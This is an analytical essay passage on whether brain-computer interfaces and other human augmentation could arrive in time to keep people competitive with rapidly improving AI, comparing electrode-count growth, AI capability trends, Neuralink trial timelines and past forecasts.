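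In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. They used three computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov credited their method of working with the machines. He argued that a weak player with a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a worse method.

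People could still contribute then because computers had recognisable weaknesses, especially in long-term planning. A good team knew which program to trust in which position. Programs are now so much stronger than any person that overruling one usually makes the move worse. Large tournaments of this kind became rare, so it is hard to say exactly when people stopped being useful. Correspondence chess still allows players to use computers, but almost every game at the top level is now a draw, so the results provide little evidence of what a person adds.

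The 2005 chess tournament shows that people can contribute while the machine still has weaknesses they can recognise, but it is poor evidence for a lasting partnership. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people may remain useful for longer in work where success is harder to define.

### Kitamura's model

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares a machine connected to the brain, added brain organoids, and a hybrid of the two to assess which could keep up with AI. The natural brain's processing capacity is Φ_H, and each addition increases it.

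| Augmentation | Total capacity | Risk to identity | Capacity for genuine consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Φ_H | None | Limited |
| Machine | Φ_H + ΔΦ′ | None | Limited |
| Organoid | Φ_H + ΔΦ | Uncontrolled | Unlimited |
| Hybrid | Φ_H + Δφ + Δφ′ | Controlled | Unlimited |

ΔΦ is the organoid's capacity and ΔΦ′ is the machine's. In the hybrid, the organoid contributes Δφ and the machine contributes Δφ′. Kitamura assumes that, with good enough engineering, all four quantities can grow without limit.

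He uses "identity risk" to mean the danger that the user will no longer be the same person. He assumes that this risk is zero without an organoid and increases with the organoid's size. Since ΔΦ = Δφ + Δφ′, Δφ is smaller than ΔΦ, so a hybrid needs less tissue than an organoid alone to reach the same total capacity and therefore has a lower identity risk.

His argument about consent starts from the assumption that any processing that determines whether consent is valid must happen in the user's brain. If the machine did all of it, the user wouldn't have consented. If the brain did all of it, the natural brain's capacity would be the limit. If they shared the work, information would still have to pass between them, and the brain could only handle so much:

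I_BMI = g(Φ_H, I_flow), where I_flow ≤ Φ_H

I_BMI is the amount of processing the user can do towards consent with a brain-machine interface, I_flow is the information that must pass between brain and machine, and g is a function that increases with both. I_BMI therefore cannot exceed g(Φ_H, Φ_H), however powerful the machine is. Kitamura counts an organoid as part of the user's brain, so the limit for a hybrid is g(Φ_H + Δφ, Φ_H + Δφ), which rises as the tissue grows.

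He then assumes that AI improves exponentially:

Φ_AI(t) = Φ_AI(0) × e^(kt)

Here k is the growth rate, not the machine speed in Amdahl's law. This produces three stages:

1. **Before t₁**, AI is less capable than the natural brain, so nobody needs augmentation.
2. **From t₁ to t₂**, a machine, an organoid or a hybrid could each keep a person competitive.
3. **After t₂**, AI exceeds what a machine can add within the limit on consent, so only an organoid or a hybrid will do.

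Kitamura assumes that people will choose the least augmentation they need, and concludes that a hybrid offers the best balance of capacity and risk.

The limit imposed by consent is the most useful part of the model. As in Amdahl's law, there is a step that a faster machine can't remove, since a person can't genuinely agree to something they haven't had time to understand. But people often give valid consent without following all the reasoning behind a decision, as when a patient agrees to an operation without knowing how to perform it. Consent may therefore limit an augmented person less than Kitamura thinks, if that person understands the main risks and alternatives.

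His assumption of unlimited capacity is much harder to defend. Suppose capacity grows in proportion to brain tissue, and AI's capacity doubles ten times after matching the natural brain. To keep up, the user would need about 1,000 extra brains' worth of tissue, which would occupy 1.2 cubic metres and use 20 kilowatts. It would have to stay outside the skull, connected through electrodes or some other interface. The flow of information would then limit the organoid as it does the machine, and Kitamura would lose his reason for treating them differently.

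Adding a person's capacity to a machine's also assumes that the two work together perfectly. Today's implants have so few channels that the machine's capacity could grow without limit while the person's ability barely changed.

In the model, machines carry no identity risk because the risk depends only on the size of the organoid. By this measure, someone who replaced their whole brain with silicon would be in no danger of becoming a different person, yet this kind of change is Schneider's main worry. Kitamura lists loss of individuality among the concerns about brain-machine interfaces but leaves it out of his comparison.

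Using added tissue to provide unlimited consent has a similar problem. Processing in an organoid counts towards the user's consent only if the organoid has become part of the user. If it was trained separately or never integrated properly, its output is no more the user's consent than a computer's output would be.

Even if all these assumptions were true, the hybrid would not keep both of its advantages. Its capacity for consent grows only when the organoid does, and a larger organoid poses a greater risk to identity. If AI keeps improving exponentially, the organoid has to keep growing too. Adding a machine might delay the identity risk from becoming unacceptable, but wouldn't prevent it.

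### Giving up the biological core

In 2010, Chalmers concluded that to match machines, people would probably have to give up their biological brains, either by replacing them gradually or by scanning them and improving the copies.

Taking the living brain out of the system would remove the bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes, because no step would have to wait for neurons. A neuron's spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, while a computer chip can switch billions of times a second. No exocortex can close that gap while living neurons still have to do part of the work.

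However, speed matters only if the slow part takes up much of the job. A person who made one important decision a week could direct a very fast machine without delaying it much. Chalmers's conclusion is strongest for someone who wants to do all the thinking an AI does, at the same speed. But to act on it, that person would have to stake their survival on a disputed theory of identity, and they would no longer count as augmented under the definition used here.

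### Setting goals and checking results

A person may not need to match the AI if they can decide what they want, let the AI do the work, and check the result. Setting a goal takes little bandwidth. A 100-word instruction contains roughly 600 bits, which take about a minute to convey at ten bits per second.

Musk similarly suggests that people could be a "source of will" for AI. He says the cortex spends much of its effort trying to satisfy the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and desire, even though the cortex is much smarter. A superior AI might serve people in the same way.

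The comparison undermines his case for a faster connection, because if the limbic system can direct the cortex without following its reasoning, a person could direct an AI the same way. The comparison is also weak evidence that the AI would cooperate. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and need that body to survive, but an AI doesn't depend on its user in this way.

Checking the results is the harder part. Some work is much easier to check than to produce. Software can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, and a programmer can test whether code gives the right output. But no one can test a plan to reform a health service this way, because its worst effects may take years to appear.

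An AI could also produce more work than a person can check. If it wrote a million words a day, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day could read only 12 per cent of them. They could check a random sample, but would probably miss rare mistakes. If one document in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, a random sample of 100 documents would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing none of these errors.

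Even with enough time, a checker can do more harm than good. Suppose an AI is right in a share a of cases. The person corrects a share r of its mistakes, but also wrongly changes a share h of its correct answers. Together they do better than the AI alone only if

r / h > a / (1 − a)

| Accuracy of the AI (a) | How many times larger r must be than h |
|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

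If an AI is right 99 per cent of the time, a person who corrected half of its mistakes but also changed 1 per cent of its correct answers would make the results worse. As AI improves, people have to become much more selective about when to intervene.

There isn't much evidence that a person joined to an AI outperforms the AI alone. epocrates reports that people were biased against algorithms in 75 per cent of studies of algorithmic advice, and that experts were the most biased. It also says that regular use of AI may erode the skills people need to supervise it. Medical Economics published an argument that doctors who oversee AI could soon make patients' care worse.

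One study cited in *Confirmation bias* tested whether people are more useful when a case is unlike anything in the AI's training data. On three difficult tasks, people and the AI together did no better than the AI alone.

There are reasons besides average accuracy to keep a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth including even if they introduce more small ones. People may also want the right to reject a plan because they dislike its aims, even if the AI has worked it out well.

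An exocortex would help a person check an AI's work if it improved the person's own judgement, since people add most when they are already good at the task. A fast connection alone would only give them more material to check. If the exocortex used the same AI model that produced the work being checked, both might miss the same mistakes, and the person would feel more certain of the result without better grounds for it.

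## Whether augmentation could arrive in time

A working exocortex wouldn't help people keep up with a superior AI if the AI came decades earlier. People who hope that augmented minds will steer the arrival of such an AI would need the exocortex even sooner, since an adult who suddenly became cleverer might still take ten years to master a new field. Whether augmentation arrives in time depends on how fast engineers can add connections to the brain, how fast AI improves, and how long it takes to test an implant in people.

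### Ten doublings

Stevenson and Kording (2011) reviewed five decades of experiments in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years.

Later estimates are shorter, partly because people fit the curve differently. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on a neuroscience blog, notes that Stevenson had since updated his figure to six years. The usual method gives every experiment equal weight. The post instead gives more weight to the largest recordings, most of them recent, and gets 4.5 years. A curve that lets progress itself accelerate gives 3.6 years. Stevenson then redid the analysis and found 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. The older figure still appears on Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* and in a retrospective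 by Musacchio (2026), *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*.

The time needed to reach a target is

T = D × log₂(target / present number)

where D is the doubling time. Going from the N1's roughly 1,000 channels to Benson-Tilsen's million links takes ten doublings, since log₂(1,000) is almost exactly 10.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Ten doublings | A million, starting from 2026 |
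|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Stevenson and Kording's 2011 estimate | 70 years | 2096 |
| 4.5 years | The faster of the later constant rates | 45 years | 2071 |
| 3.6 years | The accelerating curve's rate in 2021 | 36 years | 2062 |
| 2 years | Recording with light, mostly in animals | 20 years | 2046 |
| 1 year | An assumption | 10 years | 2036 |

xcorr projects a million neurons by 2045 using electrodes, earlier than the table's 2062, because the accelerating curve lets the doubling time go on shrinking. The author warns that ceilings or new methods could move the date a long way in either direction.

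These rates all describe laboratory recordings. An animal experiment can use several probes for an afternoon, while a human implant has to be safe and last for years. The first BrainGate participant received 96 electrodes in 2004. Neuralink's first human implant, which Noland Arbaugh received in 2024, had 1,024. That is 3.4 doublings in 20 years, or one about every six years. Two implants are too few to establish a trend, but they provide no evidence that electrode counts are growing faster in human devices than in laboratory ones. According to Scientific American, Neuralink had already shown arrays with up to 3,072 electrodes in 2019, three times as many as Arbaugh received five years later.

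Neuralink plans to move much faster. Chang and Chen, in *Neuralink implants BCI in 7 patients, unveils roadmap for whole brain interface*, report a 2025 plan for a whole-brain interface by 2028. McGill's personal newsletter, *2026 Annual Report*, lists the steps as more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. Going from 1,024 channels to 25,000 in the two years after 2026 would mean doubling about every five months. A million channels would still be 40 times the 2028 figure.

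Benson-Tilsen thinks Neuralink is on a good commercial path, but says he doesn't know of a scientific and technical path from there to much larger-scale connections. Medical demand may not lead to one, because Arbaugh controlled a cursor well with perhaps 150 working electrodes, so paralysed customers have little reason to pay for a million. Companies have more reason to add channels for artificial vision and speech, but mainly in the brain areas that handle sight and speech.

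### AI over the same years

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives this "time horizon" as 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026. The time horizon therefore doubled about eight times in three years. The number of penetrating electrodes in one person doubled twice between T15's operation in 2023 and the end of 2026, from 256 to 1,024.

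Estimates of how quickly AI time horizons double also vary. *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, or about a third of one doubling. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its own readings are nearing that limit.

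The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored 125.8, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The scale has no natural zero, so a doubling time for the score would be meaningless.

The two doubling times measure different things, so the 20-fold difference between them doesn't mean that AI is moving 20 times as fast. A channel count measures the size of a connection, while METR and Epoch measure how well a system performs. The closest match to channels in AI would be something like the number of chips. Doubling a person's channels wouldn't make them twice as clever, and might not make them cleverer at all. The time horizon is also a limited measure of ability, since a model that finishes half of a set of well-defined software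 tasks could still fail at running a laboratory.

We can compare when each might reach a threshold. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from a horizon of 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, models would complete half of such year-long tasks by mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, they would do so by spring 2030. Neither date marks the arrival of a superior AI, but both fall before the channel count reaches a million in any row of the table.

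### From paralysed volunteers to healthy buyers

Channels are only part of the wait. Before healthy people could have an implant, it would normally go through five stages.

| Stage | What it has to establish | Neuralink's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Animal work | The device is safe enough to try in a person | 2016 to May 2023 |
| Early feasibility trials | It works in a few patients, and its faults become clear | From January 2024 |
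| Pivotal trial | It is safe and effective for one condition | Approved to start in November 2026 |
| Approval for a medical need | The benefit to patients outweighs the risk | The company expects this by 2029 |
| Enhancement | The benefit outweighs the risk for someone who is well | The company hopes for a first case by 2030 |

Neuralink announced in May 2023 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its first human study (Fortune, 2023). Animal work and other preparation had taken about seven years by then, and another three and a half years passed before the pivotal trial. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices and whether the system stays safe. The company hasn't said how many people will take part.

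AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain-computer implant trial* (2026), an automated news summary, says that follow-up will last 24 months. If recruitment takes a year and the FDA's review takes another, approval would come around the end of 2030, seven years after Arbaugh's operation. According to Reuters, Neuralink gave investors a date of 2029, which is possible if the FDA accepts earlier results.

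Older devices suggest that seven years would be fairly quick. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface* places pioneering work on cochlear implants in the 1970s and their benefit to patients in the 1980s. French doctors began modern deep brain stimulation for tremor in 1987, and the FDA approved it ten years later. BrainGate put its first implant in a person in 2004 and still has no approved product. None of these devices has become a common enhancement for healthy people.

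By late November 2026 Neuralink had implanted more than 30 people. The Debrief reported that fewer than 100 people worldwide had any implanted brain-computer interface in 2025. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company said in January that its device had caused no serious harm. Even if that is still true, 30 people without a serious complication only rule out a complication rate above about 10 per cent. A healthy buyer might reasonably want a rate below 1 per cent, and showing that would take about 300 people without a serious complication.

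Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and has been adding roughly one a month. At that pace it would need more than 20 years to reach 300. Neuralink told investors it would perform 2,000 operations a year after approval, and if it does, it would reach 300 in about two months. Rare or slow harms would take longer to appear at either pace.

The last stage has no established route. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* (2026) points out that no global framework covers elective brain implants. A company needs approval to market an implant to healthy people, but once the FDA has approved a device for a disease, American doctors may generally use it for other purposes. A willing surgeon could therefore treat the first healthy user soon after the first medical approval, without any trial of enhancement, but the implant would be one designed to move a cursor.

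### What could change the dates

AI could speed up neuroscience. As a small example, Neuralink has used 50,000 hours of recordings to train its decoders, and better models might design electrodes or work out what signals to send to the brain. But AI can't shorten a patient's two years of follow-up. By Amdahl's law, that wait limits how much AI can speed up the whole process, just as a slow human partner would. Suppose each generation of implant has ten times as many channels as the last, so that three generations increase the count from 1,000 to a million. If each generation needs three years of testing in people before the next can begin, the process takes nine years even if design takes no time. Overlapping the trials could shorten this but would put volunteers at more risk.

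Superhuman AI could help more with developing augmentation, as Kurzweil expects, but by then it would be too late for augmentation to prepare anyone for superhuman AI. The help therefore has to come earlier, from weaker AI.

A slowdown in AI would directly give augmentation more time. Benson-Tilsen thinks a pause is important, though he doubts that anyone can be confident that human-level AI is close. Augmentation would need years, and pauses so far have been short. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

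Investors have put far more money into implants than philanthropists have put into raising intelligence. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, and Quartz reports that it has raised $1.3 billion in total. The philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 through a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", at most 0.6 per cent of what Neuralink raised in June 2025.

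The smaller sum could still matter, because it can fund research that companies have little reason to do. Benson-Tilsen, one of the people recommending grants, wants analyses of what kind of brain interface could greatly raise intelligence, and of ways to add connections while destroying fewer neurons, such as transplanting interface neurons. He says he doesn't know how to speed up brain interfaces, and he has more hope for choosing or editing embryos' genomes. That route is also slow, since a child born in 2030 would be 20 in 2050.

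A new method could also make the old growth rate irrelevant. Kording's *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011) argued that molecular biology might advance even faster than computers, until interpreting brain data became harder than collecting it. A graft could jump from one link to thousands if engineers gave each cell its own light source. An exocortex might also need far fewer than a million links. If tens of thousands could join two areas that barely communicate, 25,000 channels would be enough, a number Neuralink aims to reach in 2028.

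### Small gains first?

If a large gain is far off, researchers could aim for a small one. It should be easier to achieve and would arrive sooner, and its recipients could help develop the next. Benson-Tilsen calls a method weak if it adds less than one SD of intelligence and strong if it adds more than 2.5. He accepts that weak methods must in principle be easier, but would still put most of the effort into strong ones.

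He replies in part that most weak methods don't raise intelligence. They make people more alert or help them concentrate, often by correcting an impairment, and increasing the dose soon stops helping. The memory implants tested so far fit this description fairly well. He argues that the hard part is finding out what raises general intelligence at all. Someone who had done that could probably strengthen the method, so a weak method that does raise intelligence is usually an early version of a strong one.

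Small effects also need larger trials to detect, which slows down improvement.

He also thinks the benefits rise steeply with intelligence, so that raising a person's IQ from 130 to 160 adds much more to what they can contribute than raising it from 100 to 130. He marks this claim as needing a citation. If it is wrong, the case for small gains for many people is much stronger.

His own example shows how much depends on scale. Suppose a randomly chosen tenth of the population gains half an SD, or 7.5 IQ points. On a normal curve, about one person in 31,600 has an IQ of 160 or more, and about one in 4,300 has 152.5 or more. Users who started at 152.5 or more would now reach 160, so people at that level would become about seven times as common among users and 1.6 times as common overall. In a world of eight billion, that is roughly 160,000 more of them.

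Implants couldn't soon add many people with IQs above 160. Neuralink aims to perform 20,000 operations a year by 2031. If each operation raised the recipient's IQ by half a standard deviation, about four more people a year would exceed 160. Choosing recipients who were already brilliant would raise the number, but they would also have the most to lose from a failed operation.

Benson-Tilsen admits that his argument rests on the proposals he has seen and that one good counterexample could nearly refute it. He also sees an advantage in methods for adults, since the researchers developing them could use the early gains themselves. For implants, the choice between weak and strong devices may matter less than he suggests, because no company can reach a million links without building weaker devices first. Whether to test those devices for effects on reasoning is the more important choice, and researchers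 could start with volunteers who already have electrodes for medical reasons.

### The forecasters' record

Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years, and guessed that amplifying human minds would be the easier way to achieve it. By 2023 nobody had amplified a human mind to that level, but AI had advanced greatly.

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicts that in 2029 high-bandwidth connections to the brain will exist and implants to improve memory and reasoning will be coming onto the market. About three years before that date, no such implant is in a pivotal trial. It is too early to check his predictions for the 2030s and about 2045.

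Musk's forecasts are more specific.

| What Musk forecast | When he said it | When it was due | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implants usable by people without a disability | 2017 | 2025–2027 | None reported, and the company now aims for 2030 |
| First human implant | 2019 | End of 2020 | January 2024 |
| First human implant | Late 2022 | Mid-2023 | January 2024 |
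| More than 1,000 implants | Mid-2024 | 2026 | More than 30 |
| 20 to 30 further implants | January 2025 | End of 2025 | 18 by late January 2026 |

He gave the first of these forecasts to the writer Tim Urban for *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. The late-2022 forecast comes from Vance (2022), in *Musk's Neuralink plans to embed coin-sized computer brain implants into human patients*, and the January 2025 one from Fortune (2025). The figure of 1,000 is less certain because it comes from a retailer's blog, Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026* (2026), which describes it as an optimistic target.

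Musk has usually been right about what would happen but wrong about when. His predicted dates for the first operation were off by three years at first and by about seven months as it came closer, so his short-range dates are more reliable than his long-range ones. His forecasts of numbers have been less accurate. He promised "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery for 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. Surgeons implanted only about one device a month, however many the factory produced.

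Two of Neuralink's larger forecasts are still open. The company is targeting 20,000 implants a year, according to Reuters' *Neuralink targets $1 billion revenue by 2031, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). Its president, DJ Seo, said in 2025 that a healthy person would receive an implant in about three or four years. Implanting a device in one healthy volunteer would fulfill Seo's forecast without showing whether the device improves intelligence.

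Sceptics tend not to give dates, which makes their predictions harder to prove wrong. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to come into wide use as enhancements any time soon, and 12 years later they have not. Predictions of slow AI progress have held up less well. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would be better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job. Their median answer was 2050, assuming it happens this century. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

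### Three scenarios

The scenarios below all start from about 1,000 channels in 2026. Each allows seven years between the first person having enough links and medical approval, as in the estimate for Neuralink's current device, and assumes that healthy people can have the implant straight away. They also assume, generously, that somebody has worked out what to connect and that the brain learns to use it during the trials.

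| | The old rate continues | Channels double every year | Few links are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links needed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 25,000 |
| First person with that many | 2096 | 2036 | 2028, if Neuralink meets its target |
| Available to healthy people | 2103 | 2043 | 2035 |
| If superior AI arrives in 2030 | 73 years late | 13 years late | 5 years late |
| If superior AI arrives in 2050 | 53 years late | 7 years early | 15 years early |

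The AI dates are assumptions too. The earlier one assumes the METR trend leads to superior AI soon after models can do year-long tasks, which it may not. The later one uses the experts' median, although an AI could meet their definition without being superintelligent.

At the old rate, augmentation would arrive at least half a century after both dates, and no plausible pause in AI would last that long. With yearly doubling, it would arrive seven years before the later date, but that may be too little time for the first augmented people to master a field and influence what happens. Yearly doubling would also require channel counts in people to grow about six times as fast as they have since 2004.

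Only the few-links scenario leaves a gap that a pause of several years could close. It also has the weakest evidence, because its figure of 25,000 links comes from speculation about joining brain areas that barely communicate. Animal experiments could test that idea long before 2035. Researchers could place 100, 1,000 and 10,000 links between the same two areas in different animals, give them all the same practice on a hard task, and see whether performance keeps rising with the number of links.
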